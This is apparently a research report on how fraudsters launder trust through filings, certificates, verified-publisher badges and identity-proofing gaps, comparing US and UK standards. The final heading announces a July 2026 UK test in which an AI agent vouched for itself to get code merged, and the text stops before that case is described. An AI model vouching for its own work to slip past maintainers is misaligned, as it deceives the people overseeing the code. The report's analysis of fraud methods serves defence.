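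The SEC spokesman instead favored holding filers responsible afterwards. The agency did find Nedev quickly, and his penalty was nearly a hundred times his alleged gain from Avon. But people who had bought shares at close to $8.00 were left to sell them for whatever they could get. Senator Charles Grassley, who had written to the SEC about the hoax, objected that the damage to the markets has already happened by the time regulators catch somebody.

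### Advisers who were never registered

The more profitable false filings of recent years did not target share prices. An exempt reporting adviser is a firm that advises only private funds, such as hedge funds, and doesn't have to register with the SEC. It must still file part of Form ADV, a public disclosure form. Opalesque (2026), a hedge fund news service, calls the filing a "cheap and convincing badge of legitimacy". The SEC does not review these advisers' abilities or issue them certificates.

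On 27 August 2026 the SEC charged 38 supposed advisers over forms they had filed in 2025 and 2026. According to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), they listed offices in Colorado where they had no presence and telephone numbers that were dead or belonged to other businesses. Many reported the same ownership structure and figures as one another. They named one of two accounting firms as auditor, and neither firm appears in any public register of accountants, much like the auditor of Gofer Mining. Some of the advisers' websites showed a fake certificate of SEC registration. This time the SEC removed the filings from its site. (Advisers submit Form ADV through a separate system, so these cases don't show that EDGAR Next has failed.)

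BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange, which the SEC sued that October, took the method further. According to Washington State's Department of Financial Institutions, each company incorporated in Colorado. BG Wealth then filed with the SEC as an exempt reporting adviser, and DSJ filed with the Treasury's financial crime unit as a money services business. Both also made fake certificates. Nobody had approved the forms they filed, but according to the Texas State Securities Board, their promoters told investors that the SEC had fully licensed and vetted both companies.

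Law360's *SEC Claims Crypto Firms' Bogus Filings Fueled $130M Scam* reports that the SEC alleges investors lost $130 million. Nobody can say how much of that they invested because of the filings. The scheme also promised very high returns and paid people to recruit others, and a friend's recommendation may well have persuaded more investors than a form on the SEC's website.

Still, the difference from Avon is enormous, probably in part because Avon and BlackRock were real companies that could tell reporters they knew nothing about the filings. Each price rise ended soon after the denial. BG Wealth had filed in its own name, so there was no other company to deny it.

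## Website certificates and verified software publishers

A company can pass for another by choosing the right name, even if all its filings are truthful. Security researcher Ian Carroll demonstrated this in 2017 with website certificates, which browsers use to check that they have reached the correct site.

A certificate is a file digitally signed by a company called a certificate authority, or issuer. To get an ordinary one, a site's owner only has to prove that they control the site's address, and the issuer often doesn't know who the owner is. A thief who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address controls that address, so he can get a certificate, and his visitors will see the same padlock as the bank's. Krebs on Security (2018) quotes John LaCour of the security company PhishLabs, who warned that the presence or absence of a certificate "doesn't tell you anything about a site's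 legitimacy".

An extended validation (EV) certificate adds the legal name of the company behind the site. According to *EV Certificates & DigiCert* (Rowley and Hollebeek, 2018), a browser maker and the financial industry wanted EV so that customers could tell real banks from phishing sites that imitate banks to steal passwords. EV became widely available in 2007. The issuer confirms that the company is incorporated and in good standing, checks its address and phone number, and confirms that the person ordering the certificate has the authority to do so. PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019), the issuers' defence of EV, likens the process to banks' "know your customer" checks. Browsers used to display the company's name next to the web address, often in green.

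Issuers look up these details in government registers and commercial directories. So the visitor relies on the browser, the browser relies on the issuer, and the issuer relies partly on a company register.

### Stripe, Inc of Kentucky

Stripe, Inc, a well-known company that processes card payments for other websites, is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll incorporated another Stripe, Inc in Kentucky for $100, then paid the issuer Comodo $77 for an extended validation (EV) certificate in its name. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll's figures of less than an hour of work and about 48 hours from incorporation to certificate.

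He could do this because each American state keeps its own company register. *Final part of phishing with EV* explains that incorporating in Delaware does not give a company the exclusive right to its name in Kentucky.

Unlike Gofer Mining, which had to lie about its connection to Barclays, Carroll got his certificate without lying. His company existed and was in good standing, he had authority to act for it, and he controlled the web address. Rowley and Hollebeek, who worked for the rival issuer DigiCert, accepted that the guidelines allowed the certificate. They thought no issuer would have questioned the company if it had sold widgets. But none of the checks on the list established whether this was the Stripe that handles payments, which is what a visitor about to type in a card number wants to know.

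EV certificates list the state of incorporation, which was enough to tell the two companies apart. But browsers displayed only the name and country, which were the same for both. Apple's Safari also showed the company name in place of the web address. Willison's *Extended Validation is Broken* quotes Carroll's observation that an attacker therefore wouldn't need a convincing address.

### Can accurate information be misleading?

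Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018. Another issuer, GoDaddy, then gave the same company a new one and soon revoked it too. Hardeman (2018), in *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*, started an argument about this on a mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

The industry's rules require issuers to revoke a certificate if they find its information "inaccurate or misleading". Wayne Thayer of Mozilla thought this applied. Eric Mill, another participant, replied that the certificate correctly described Carroll's company, and asked why the payment company deserved one more. Hardeman answered that anyone who recognises the name Stripe expects the payment company, so a true statement can still mislead. He seems right about what visitors expect. But an issuer that follows his advice has to decide which companies are famous enough to own a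 name, and as Mill pointed out, nobody had given issuers fair rules for that.

Comodo eventually apologised for revoking Carroll's certificate, because he had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with it, and offered him a new one (Sectigo, *On Comodo CA’s Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*, 2018).

DigiCert, by contrast, refused requests for certificates in the names of Stripe and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, because the well-known companies with those names were already its customers. Rowley and Hollebeek admitted that this policy lets whoever orders first block others from using a name, and that an impostor DigiCert turns away can go to a competitor. Browsers displayed every issuer's EV certificates the same way, so DigiCert's extra care did little for visitors to a site with another issuer's certificate.

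Carroll also tested Dun & Bradstreet, one of the directories behind the checks, which had also listed Gofer Mining. *Concerns with Dun & Bradstreet as a QIIS* (Carroll, 2018) reports that it accepted false addresses for two of his companies, the Kentucky Stripe and a Cloudflare, Inc that he had also registered in Kentucky. The false Cloudflare address was one street number away from the real Cloudflare's. He then ordered EV certificates for both companies. The Cloudflare order passed validation, including a phone call, but the call was circular corroboration because the directory entry listed Carroll's own phone number. Comodo deleted both orders before issuing any certificates, and Dun & Bradstreet banned his account.

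Under the rules at the time, a directory could qualify as a source if other industries relied on it and its owner updated it at least once a year, which comes close to formally allowing trust laundering. The issuer also had to check the directory's accuracy, and could not use information that it knew the company had supplied and nobody had verified. Ryan Sleevi, another participant in the discussion, proposed that issuers use only government registers. Carroll liked the idea but said the state registers he had seen didn't normally list a phone number, so an issuer would still need to find one elsewhere.

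### Why browsers hid the name

While the issuers argued about which names to allow, Google tested whether people paid attention to them. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-week experiment in January 2019, in which Chrome hid the company name from 1% of users and kept showing it to a comparison group of the same size. Each group had millions of people.

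People who could no longer see the name didn't become more hesitant to type in a password or card number, which suggests the name wasn't protecting them. Both groups submitted about 43 forms for every hundred EV pages they opened. They also let Chrome fill in their card details about equally often and spent about the same time on each page. Of the 20 most popular EV sites, only one had a statistically significant drop in visits, and the drop was small.

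The experiment simulated an attack that uses a perfect copy of a site, where the missing name was the only clue. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't show whether the name helps someone who is already suspicious.

They also ran a survey that came closer to Carroll's trick. They showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC. The company name was always right, but some people saw the wrong country next to it, such as Russia or Mexico. The wrong country did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in, and no more than 8% of any group noticed something odd about it. One who did wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." If two companies with the same name were registered in different American states, the country shown would be the same for both, so people could not use it to tell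 them apart.

Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018. Chrome followed in September 2019 and Firefox that October, according to the schedule in Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. Both moved the name to a panel that opens when a user clicks the padlock. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, gave three main reasons for the change: the name did not protect users as intended, took up space and could be "actively confusing". Hofmann (2019), in *Intent to Ship*, said Mozilla made its decision partly because nobody had found a fix for the same-name certificates in 18 months.

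Issuers still sell EV certificates. The CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on the rules, published version 2.0.4 of its *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* in August 2026.

### The issuers' defence

The best argument for EV is that phishers hardly ever used it. The PKI Consortium cites these figures from researchers at RWTH Aachen University. This report adds the likelihood ratio in the last column.

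| Certificate | Share of phishing sites | Share of genuine sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV | 0.4% | 7% | 17.5 |
| Organisation-validated (a lighter check of the company) | 15% | 35% | 2.3 |
| Let's Encrypt (free and automated, checks control of the address) | 34% | 17% | 0.5 |

The shares include only sites that had a certificate of any kind. A ratio of 17.5 is strong evidence that a site is genuine, and far better than Edelman found for the TRUSTe seal. In a separate count of 3,494 phishing sites with certificates, none had an EV certificate.

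But these figures come from a time when few people looked at the company name, so phishers had little reason to pay for a certificate that showed one. Twitter's verified candidates included only one known fake for a similar reason. If browsers had made the name more prominent and taught people to look for it, as the issuers wanted, a false name would have become more valuable.

The PKI Consortium replies that a phisher could use each company only once. The issuer would probably revoke the certificate and add the company to a flag list, and the issuers were setting up a common list so that the company couldn't get a certificate from another issuer. This would make phishing more expensive, but by Carroll's figures a replacement company and certificate cost $177 and took two days. The risk of leaving a trail for the police might deter phishers more than the expense.

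Even with a better display, a missing company name would barely be a warning, because 93% of genuine sites in the Aachen figures had no EV certificate. It would help only people who remembered that the site normally showed one.

The issuers had better support for their complaints about the alternatives. Without the name, people have to judge a site by its web address, which many find hard to read. Google's researchers tried several ways of highlighting the important part of the address, and none made a significant difference. Browsers also block known phishing sites, but the PKI Consortium cites a 2018 test in which Google's filter protected users from only about 79% of new ones at first. That rose to 95% after two days, but most phishing sites have shut down by then.

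Both sides had a stake in the outcome, since the issuers sold EV certificates and the researchers worked for Google, which was about to hide them. But Google measured what millions of people did, while the issuers mostly had to argue about what people might do with a better display and some training.

### Microsoft's verified publishers

An app can read someone's work email without their password. Microsoft shows the user a consent screen listing the permissions the app is requesting, and if the user agrees, the app gets a token that gives it access. If the app's publisher has proved its identity through Microsoft's partner programme, the screen also shows a blue "verified" badge.

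In December 2022 attackers used this badge against organisations mainly in Britain and Ireland. Microsoft's *Threat actor consent phishing campaign abusing the verified publisher process* (2023) reports that they joined the partner programme by posing as real companies, added the verified status to their own apps, and used the apps to steal email.

Proofpoint's *The Dangerous Consequences of Threat Actors Abusing Microsoft’s “Verified Publisher” Status* describes three apps from three false publishers. Two of the apps were named "Single Sign On (SSO)" and the third was named "Meeting". All three used an old version of Zoom's logo. The users who gave them access included finance and marketing staff, managers and executives. In two cases, Microsoft verified the publisher one day after the attackers created the app.

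Proofpoint, a security company, first saw the apps on 6 December and told Microsoft on 20 December. The campaign ended on 27 December. Microsoft says it discovered the campaign on 15 December, so it had presumably heard from somebody else first. Microsoft disabled the apps and the attackers' accounts, emailed the affected customers, brought in its Digital Crimes Unit and tightened its vetting of partners. A spokesperson described the number of affected customers as limited, according to The Record's *Microsoft notifies UK customers affected by hackers abusing ‘verified publisher’ tag*.

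The partner programme checked the publisher's identity but not what the app did with people's email, so even a correct badge would have shown only who published the app. Here the identity was false as well. Avon and BlackRock had exposed the false filings about them within hours, but the companies impersonated here had little chance of finding out because, as Proofpoint notes, the process required no contact between them and the impostor. Microsoft would have made an independent check if it had contacted each company using details it had found for itself.

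### Signed malware

Software publishers also use certificates to sign their programs, so that users' computers can verify who made a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Security software often treats a program with a valid signature as less risky, so criminals will pay for one.

Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes the best-documented recent case. Fox Tempest is Microsoft's name for a group that fraudulently obtained more than 1,000 certificates through Artifact Signing, Microsoft's own signing service for software developers. The group used them to sign other criminals' malware for $5,000 to $9,000. One customer had it sign a fake Microsoft Teams installer, so a Microsoft service in effect vouched for the forgery. The customer then bought advertisements to reach people searching for the real installer. The fake one gave the attackers remote access to the victim's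 computer, and in some cases they went on to deploy ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays.

Applicants to Artifact Signing must pass an identity check. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used stolen identities from the United States and Canada. CyberScoop reports that a Microsoft lawyer, Steven Masada, also described fabricated identities and impersonation of legitimate organisations.

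Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours. A short life limits the harm from one stolen certificate, but it helps much less against someone who can keep getting new ones. Axios' *Microsoft disrupts service selling fake certificates to ransomware gangs* (2026) reports that Microsoft got a court order in May 2026 to seize the service's websites and other infrastructure. Microsoft has now revoked more than 1,000 certificates. The service ran for about a year from May 2025, so the group averaged nearly three new certificates a day. Revoking even the expired certificates was worthwhile, because a program signed and time-stamped while its certificate was valid normally stays acceptable after the certificate expires.

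### When software accepts the credential

A post office clerk can question a misspelt city on a licence, though few do in practice. Software that verifies a signature checks whether it is backed by a trusted issuer's certificate and whether the file has changed since it was signed. Fox Tempest's malware correctly passed both tests. Every computer that ran them would have got the same result, without anyone reading the publisher's name or asking how it got the certificate.

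The consent screens needed a person's approval only once. After that, the attackers' software could keep reading the victim's email without asking again, and most of the tokens lasted for more than a year. Proofpoint warns people not to trust an app just because it has a badge. It also advises organisations to let staff approve only apps that come from verified publishers and ask for low-risk permissions. This is sensible because it keeps out everyone who can't get a badge, but it also makes a false badge more useful to attackers, since software then uses the badge to decide which apps staff may approve.

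Returning the final check to a person might not help much. The people in Google's survey were shown the wrong country and were mostly willing to log in anyway. Having a person examine the applicant more carefully before issuing the credential would probably help more, because software will then repeat that one decision on every computer that trusts the issuer.

Automation makes mistakes quicker to undo. Once Microsoft disabled the false publishers' apps, the apps lost their remaining access everywhere, usually within 60 to 90 minutes. But someone first has to notice the problem and then find all of it. Microsoft had been tracking Fox Tempest since September 2025, and the group was still getting new certificates in February 2026.

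## Identity-proofing standards: what they require and which frauds they would stop

The American and British governments have each published detailed rules for checking a person's identity before issuing a credential. The American rules are in SP 800-63A-4, the current version of which was issued in July 2025 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Federal agencies use them, and private companies can adopt them. The British rules are in Good Practice Guide 45 (GPG 45). Either set would have stopped much of the fraud in the earlier cases, but someone who holds a genuine document issued on false evidence could still pass.

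### Resolution, validation and verification

Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the American standard, divide identity proofing into three steps.

1. Resolution establishes which person the applicant claims to be. The identity service (the organisation doing the checking) normally collects a name, a date of birth, an address and a government number, which should pick out one person among everybody it serves.
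2. Validation establishes whether the evidence is genuine and the details are correct. The service examines the document and compares the details with somebody else's records.
3. Verification establishes whether the evidence belongs to the applicant. The service can compare the applicant's face with the photograph on the document, for example, or send a code to an address linked to it.

Verification proves little if validation has failed, because it may tie the applicant to a false document. Software that compares faces must wrongly match no more than one pair in 10,000 and wrongly reject no more than one in 100. A genuine holder is therefore at least 9,900 times as likely to match as someone using a stranger's licence. That likelihood ratio falls to about 1 for GAO's investigator, who would match as readily as a genuine holder because he had put his own photograph on the forged licence.

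Scanning a document is much less exact. Temoshok and colleagues allow the software to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. At those limits, a genuine document is nine times as likely to pass as a fraudulent one. If one document in ten is fraudulent, about 1.2% of those that pass the scan will be too, leaving them for the comparison with outside records to catch.

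None of this establishes whether the applicant deserves what they are applying for. The standard leaves eligibility to whoever runs the service.

### Grades of evidence, and how the issuer checked

The American standard has three grades of evidence. NIST gives examples of each:

| Grade | How the issuer should have checked the holder | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | By formal procedures | Bank account, phone account, student card |
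| Strong | By written procedures under regular public or regulatory oversight | Physical driving licence, military identity card |
| Superior | By written procedures meant to give high confidence, with staff attending the enrolment | US passport, mobile driving licence, federal employee's smart card |

Strong and superior evidence must also include a photograph or other biometric (a measurement of the body, such as a fingerprint), and superior evidence needs a digital signature from the issuer.

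The middle column covers the previous step in the chain, which is how the issuer checks identity. Even a well-printed card doesn't qualify as strong if its issuer gives it to anyone who asks. But the grade depends on how the issuer is supposed to work, not on whether a clerk followed the process for a particular card. For fair and strong evidence, the identity service needs only a "reasonable expectation" that the issuer confirmed the holder's identity, and doesn't have to find out which breeder documents the issuer accepted.

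The identity card that GAO's investigator got in Washington with counterfeit papers would count as strong evidence, and a passport obtained the same way would count as superior. With such a passport, he could probably have passed even the highest American level of identity proofing, because the signature would be real, the photograph would be of him, and the State Department's records would match the passport.

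NIST's examples do not include birth certificates, which would probably fail the requirement that evidence support verification because they usually contain nothing that links them to the holder. Leaving them out makes sense for a bank or a benefits office, but somebody still has to examine the birth certificate when an applicant gets a first licence or passport.

### Authoritative and credible sources

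The American standard lets an identity service use either authoritative or credible sources. An authoritative source is the issuer of a document or fact, or somebody with direct access to the issuer's records. State motor vehicle departments are authoritative about driving licences, and so is the national service through which other organisations can query them. A credible source has information traceable to an authoritative source, or information from several places that it has compared for accuracy and consistency. A credible source must also be regulated, for example by the US law on credit reporting.

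Credit bureaus seem to fit the definition of a credible source, but their records can include invented borrowers. The New Jersey ring gave the bureaus favourable reports on people it had made up, and several such reports would agree with one another. Comparing sources helps only if they got their information independently. To detect invented people, a service would do better to query the SSA, but the standard does not require this.

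### What each level requires

The standard has three identity assurance levels (IALs) and a lower category with no identity proofing. The SEC accepts that category from people who log in to EDGAR.

| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One piece, of any grade | One fair and one strong, or two strong, or one superior | Same as IAL2 |
| Where | Online or on site | Online or on site | On site, with a trained agent attending |
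| Evidence the applicant must be tied to | One piece | Every piece, or only the strongest if staff attend on site | The strongest piece, by a face or other biometric |
| Biometric sample kept | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Main threats | Automated applications, invented people, stolen personal details | Also basic forgeries and stolen documents | Also more sophisticated forgeries and deception |

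(A fair document needs a photograph or other biometric to count at IAL1, unless the service can validate it digitally.)

IAL3 doesn't require better documents than IAL2, but an agent must watch as the service takes a biometric sample from the applicant. The applicant either meets the agent in person or goes to a booth that the service controls, where the agent watches by video. This makes it much harder to impersonate a real person. However, almost all the extra effort goes into checking that the applicant matches the document. An IAL3 credential can rest on the same driving licence as an IAL2 one, and if a clerk issued that licence on false papers, the agent is no more likely to find out.

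### Fraud checks and forged video

Identity services must check death records at every assurance level. That check would have stopped GAO's application in the name of a man who died in 1965. The services must also watch for automated attacks, guard against corrupt staff, and have a way to warn relying parties about suspected fraud.

Under the standard, staff should tell applicants who fail how to resolve the problem without revealing which detail was wrong. Otherwise, an applicant can correct that detail and try again. The standard's term for this is "data washing". In 2010, GAO's investigator phoned about an application and was told that his birth year didn't match, which staff should not reveal under this rule.

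Temoshok and colleagues also recommend, but do not require, that a service check how long the applicant's phone account has existed, whether the mailing address has features associated with fraud, and whether one device is used for repeated applications. These checks work best against large-scale fraud. The New Jersey ring had about four invented people for every address it used, so a lender that looked at the applications together might have noticed the repeated addresses.

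A service may also search its database for the applicant's face under another name. The same investigator appeared in all four of GAO's 2008 applications, so this search could have exposed every one after the first. The standard allows false matches in up to one in 1,000 searches, and a person must review each match before the service refuses anyone, because the applicant may, for example, have a twin.

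In remote checks, the camera image may also be fake. An attacker can use AI to make a video of someone else's face, then insert it between the camera and the service's software so that it appears to be live. The standard calls this an injection attack. Services must check the image for signs of forgery and for signs that it didn't come from a real camera. They must also test their detection software on known forgeries and give relying parties the results on request. On a video call, the service's agent must ask the applicant to do unpredictable things, such as move an object in front of their face.

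A separate test covers attempts to fool a real camera, for instance with a mask, and a system passes only if fewer than 7% succeed. Temoshok and colleagues concede that all these defences together can't stop every forged-video attack. The defences also would not have applied to GAO's investigator, because he appeared in person before a clerk.

### When the usual documents are missing

Some people can't meet the ordinary requirements because they are homeless, have lost their papers in a disaster or have never had a bank account. For them, the standard recommends having specially trained staff, called trusted referees, who can consider unusual cases at IAL1 or IAL2. A referee might accept proof of a recent move from someone whose licence shows an old address.

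If no outside records exist, the referee may compare the applicant's other papers with the strongest piece of evidence, much as the postal clerk did for GAO's investigator. The referee is better trained than the clerk was and must record the applicant's evidence and the resulting decision, but the comparison is no more independent.

The applicant can also bring an "applicant reference", someone who vouches for them. The service must first check the reference's identity to at least the level the applicant wants. This discourages casual lying, because investigators would have a real person to question if the vouch was false, but it doesn't establish that the reference is honest.

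### The British scores

*How to prove and verify someone's identity*, the November 2024 text of GPG 45, uses five scores, which cover the strength of the evidence, its validity, the history of the claimed identity, the risk of fraud, and whether the identity belongs to the applicant. Each score goes up to 4, except fraud risk, which goes up to 3. The guide lists the combinations of scores that give low, medium, high or very high confidence. A service can't add the scores together, so a high score on one check makes up for a low score on another only if a listed combination allows it.

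The new version of the text, *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (2026), became final in June. According to *Final release of the 1.0 trust framework* (2026), the government expected it to take effect on 1 September. The new text keeps the same named combinations and mainly changes the rules on vouching.

The United States and Britain sometimes value the same evidence differently. A bank account is only fair evidence in the United States, but a British current account has a strength of 3 out of a maximum of 4, the same as a photocard driving licence. In Britain, a birth certificate has a strength of 2 and a British biometric passport has a strength of 4.

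The guide also has a looser definition of an authoritative source. A credit reference agency can be authoritative about bank accounts, and a source can qualify by getting its information from another authoritative source, such as another identity scheme. The source must protect the information from tampering and keep it up to date, but the definition doesn't limit how many times the information can pass from one source to the next.

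### One applicant under both standards

Suppose Ruth Ellison applies online for a pension account. She has a driving licence and has used the same bank account for three years, but she has no passport.

An American service would begin with Ruth's name, birth date, address and Social Security number. It would scan her licence with her phone's camera, compare her details with official records and confirm that she is not listed as dead. It would then match a live image of her to the licence photograph. To tie her to the bank account as well, it could send a tiny payment and ask her to report the amount. One strong and one fair piece of evidence, both tied to her, are enough for IAL2. Finally, it would notify her at a confirmed postal address or phone number. If a thief had applied in her name, that notice might be how she first learned of it, but if the identity were invented, there would be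 no real Ruth to complain.

A British service could use the licence as its only document and treat the bank account as history. These are her scores, next to what one combination requires for medium confidence and another for high:

| Check | What the service does | Ruth's score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Accepts a photocard driving licence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Validity | Confirms that the licence is current and matches the issuer's records | 2 | 2 | 3 |
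| Activity history | Finds three years of bank transactions | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Fraud risk | Finds no sign of theft, and finds her on the electoral roll | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Verification | Matches her live image to the licence photograph | 2 | 2 | 3 |

She reaches medium. Her long history can't raise her to high, which requires a closer examination of the licence and a stricter match to her face.

Now suppose Ruth doesn't exist, and a licensing office issued the card to a fraudster who presented a false birth certificate. The licence is genuine, the issuer's record agrees with it, and the photo matches the fraudster's face. In the United States, the false Ruth could still fail when the service checks her Social Security number. In Britain, she would struggle to show a history of activity, because a newly invented person has had no time to build one.

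Activity history is the best scored requirement in GPG 45 that the American standard lacks. An honest adult can meet it with little effort, but a fraudster may need months. It doesn't stop patient fraudsters, since the people who invent borrowers already spend months or years on each. The score also depends on who checked the person's identity. A year of dealings with organisations that never checked it scores 1, while a year with a bank scores 4, on the assumption that the bank followed the money laundering rules. If the bank accepted the false licence, its transaction records count as evidence for the false identity.

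GPG 45 sets some requirements for independence. Where a service uses several documents, different organisations must have issued them, or one organisation must have used a different identity check for each. But two organisations may have relied on the same birth certificate. The top score for fraud risk requires more than one "independent" source, but the guide uses "independent" to mean separate from the team checking the applicant, so the sources could still share data with each other.

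The treatment of passports seems weaker. One combination for medium confidence requires no activity history if the applicant has a biometric passport, because the guide assumes that the passport office has already established that the person exists. GAO's investigator, who used forged licences, showed that this assumption can be wrong. The guide's definition of strength 4 does require the issuer to have matched the person to an image from an authoritative source, which the forged licences were not. But the guide lists passports as an example of strength 4, so a service is unlikely to investigate how the passport office checked a particular applicant.

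### Companies and the legal entity identifier

Neither standard covers companies. The American one applies only to people, and *UK digital verification services trust framework (1.0) pre-release* (2026) limits the British rules to individuals.

The nearest equivalent for organisations is the legal entity identifier, or LEI, a 20-character code that many firms need before they can make certain financial trades. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system, and separate organisations issue the codes. The record behind each code has two parts, which GLEIF (2025) calls "who is who" and "who owns whom". One seller charges $50 a year and promises an application that takes minutes (*What documents are required for LEI registration?*).

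The LEI deals well with confusion over names. Tax Policy Associates (2025) describes a false "UBS Group AG Ltd" in Britain, which the real bank took to a tribunal. The tribunal and Companies House replaced the company's name with its company number, but its owners then renamed it Goldman Sachs Finance Ltd. A reader who followed the number would have seen that both names belonged to one company, and an LEI makes the same check possible across borders. LEIs would also have distinguished the two companies called Stripe, Inc, though a visitor would still have needed to know which code belonged to the payments firm.

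When an organisation applies, the LEI issuer compares its details with a register. GLEIF's *Registration Authorities List* contains more than 1,000 registers and similar sources that issuers can refer to. GLEIF then has three labels for the result:

- "Fully corroborated" means that every detail matched a public authoritative source.
- "Partially corroborated" means that at least one detail could not be matched to such a source.
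- "Entity supplied only" means that no public authoritative source exists, so the issuer has reviewed what the organisation sent but can't confirm it independently.

These labels are much more informative than a bare "verified" badge, but "fully corroborated" means only that the record agrees with the register. Before the recent reforms, an issuer that checked an applicant's details against Companies House would have been comparing two copies of the applicant's own statement.

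EULERM Ltd, one of the suspicious companies in the search for fake banks, obtained an LEI in 2020. Tax Policy Associates (2025) reports that its website called it the global market leader in credit insurance, but contacts in that market had never heard of it. Its founder claimed to have paid €72 million for her shares, but the 2022 accounts showed the cash as £72 million. Tax Policy Associates assumes the company is some sort of scam. The LEI may still have been accurate in every detail, because a company with that name and number did exist.

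The labels can rank a fake firm above an honest one. A fake bank can get "fully corroborated" if its country has an open register that accepts filings unchecked, while an honest business in a country with no public register gets "entity supplied only". To fix this, GLEIF would also have to grade registers on whether anyone checks filings before accepting them. The identity checks that Companies House introduced in 2025 would presumably improve Britain's grade for directors' names but not for accounts.

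Taggart (2024), the founder of OpenCorporates, which collects data from company registers, recommends careful wording in *UK Companies House Strategic Intelligence Assessment*. He argues that a register creates a legal entity, which may or may not have a real business attached. "Legal entity identifier" is an accurate name by that standard, but confusion starts when a customer takes the code as a sign of a real business.

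### Which of the earlier frauds would remain

| Case | What would have caught it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Three passports obtained with counterfeit licences | Validation, by checking the licence with the state that supposedly issued it | A genuine licence issued on false papers |
| The passport obtained with a genuine D.C. identity card | Perhaps the requirement for a second piece of evidence at IAL2 | The same applicant with one more genuine document |
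| Invented directors of UK companies | Validation, or the British checks on history and fraud risk | Real people acting as fronts |
| False accounts and a false auditor | Nothing in either standard or in the LEI | The whole fraud |
| The iShares XRP Trust | Verification, if Delaware had checked the BlackRock director named on the form | A filer who uses their own name and claims to act for BlackRock |

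Whether the standard would have stopped the fraudulent passport applications depends on how thoroughly the State Department would have followed it. The application with a five-year-old's Social Security number should have failed a required comparison of records, and the one with a dead man's number would have failed the death check. The July 2008 application is less certain to have failed, because its number belonged to an invented adult and might well have matched the SSA's records. Checking the licence number with West Virginia would have exposed the forgery, but the standard only recommends that check.

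All four applications also included a false New York birth certificate. The American standard gives the State Department no particular reason to examine it, because a birth certificate is mainly evidence of citizenship. A passport office has to establish citizenship as well as identity, so it needs to check with the birth registrar at any level of identity proofing.

British directors who prove their identity through GOV.UK One Login now go through a check that *Checking users' identities* rates as medium confidence under GPG 45. This is a sensible defence against invented people and strangers using stolen details. High confidence would add protection against impostors who know the victim well, such as relatives, but it wouldn't help with Michail Roerich or a front director.

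Gofer could also have misled an LEI issuer. Its false claim that Barclays owned its parent company appeared in documents on the official register, so an issuer that relied on those documents could have recorded Barclays as the corroborated owner. Asking Barclays would have shown that the claim was false.

In the XRP case, an identity check alone couldn't have established whether the filer had authority to act for BlackRock. A stranger who copied a BlackRock director's name from an earlier form would have failed any real check on that director. But a stranger filing under their own name would have passed, and the register would have contained much the same false trust. The LEI seller's method would have done a little better, because it checks trusts and funds against EDGAR, which had no application for an XRP fund, and may request documents naming their representatives if they are not registered.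 It would have been less useful against a hoaxer who had already filed something on EDGAR.

### Exclusion, privacy and money

The American standard allows a document scan to reject up to 10% of genuine documents and a face match to reject up to 1% of genuine people. At those limits, the two checks together could turn away about 11% of honest applicants on the first attempt, or 981 of the 9,000 in the earlier calculation. Many would succeed on a second try with better light. Trusted referees matter a great deal for the rest, but the standard only recommends them, so a service can comply without any.

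Error rates may also differ between groups. The standard requires that a face-matching system perform no more than 25% worse for any sex, age or skin-tone group than it does overall. If the system wrongly rejects 0.6% of people overall, it may wrongly reject up to 0.75% of any one group.

Britain has tried to help people without documents by making vouching easier. *Announcing the 1.0 trust framework* (2026) presents vouching as a way to check identity for lower-risk uses. The person vouching must hold a listed position of authority, which keeps out a fraudster's friends but may also exclude the only people who know a homeless applicant. Every certified service must now report on inclusion, not just those that check or store identities. This should make it harder for a service to overlook which applicants are failing, though it won't directly admit anyone.

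Stronger checks collect more personal data about everyone. At IAL3 the service has to keep a biometric sample, and if that sample is stolen, a person can't replace their face the way they would replace a card. The American standard requires consent for biometrics and a published deletion policy. It also suggests that a source answer yes or no instead of sending personal details, as the SSA already does for banks.

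Digitally signed evidence also protects privacy, because the service can check the signature without telling the issuer where the applicant is applying. But the service then loses a chance to learn whether the issuer has since discovered a fraud. NIST lists a check for revoked documents alongside the signature check, but only "if available".

GPG 45 argues that organisations can share the cost of identity checks by reusing one another's, and that consistent checks leave fewer weak organisations for fraudsters to target. Consistency is therefore a good defence against fraudsters who shop around. The American standard similarly requires each service to design its different proofing routes to give comparable assurance overall.

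Reuse also makes trust laundering possible, because each new relying party may see only that someone else was satisfied. Both countries have tried to keep the earlier check visible through the following rules, though neither rule requires relying parties to read the information. An American service with several routes to IAL2 must record which one an applicant took and make that information available to relying parties. Under the new British rules, services that store identities for people must be able to share the original check's level of confidence and the source of the information.

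Britain is also introducing a "UK CertifID" mark, which services certified under the new rules can display to show that an accredited auditor has examined them. The process behind the mark is fairly solid, with real checks at each step. A national body accredits the auditors, the auditors certify the services, and the services check the customers. But a certified service can check identities to any of the four levels of confidence, and the mark looks the same for all of them.

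## The UK test of July 2026, in which an AI agent vouched for itself

Fox Tempest's customers paid thousands of dollars for a signature on their malware. An attacker targeting open-source software can instead ask a project's maintainers to add the malicious code, which they would then publish under the project's name.

Anyone may read and copy the code of an open-source program and propose changes to it. Many open-source projects are on GitHub, where a contributor submits a pull request that shows the proposed changes line by line. A maintainer, who controls the official copy, then merges the changes or rejects them. On a small project, the maintainer may be one unpaid person with little spare time.

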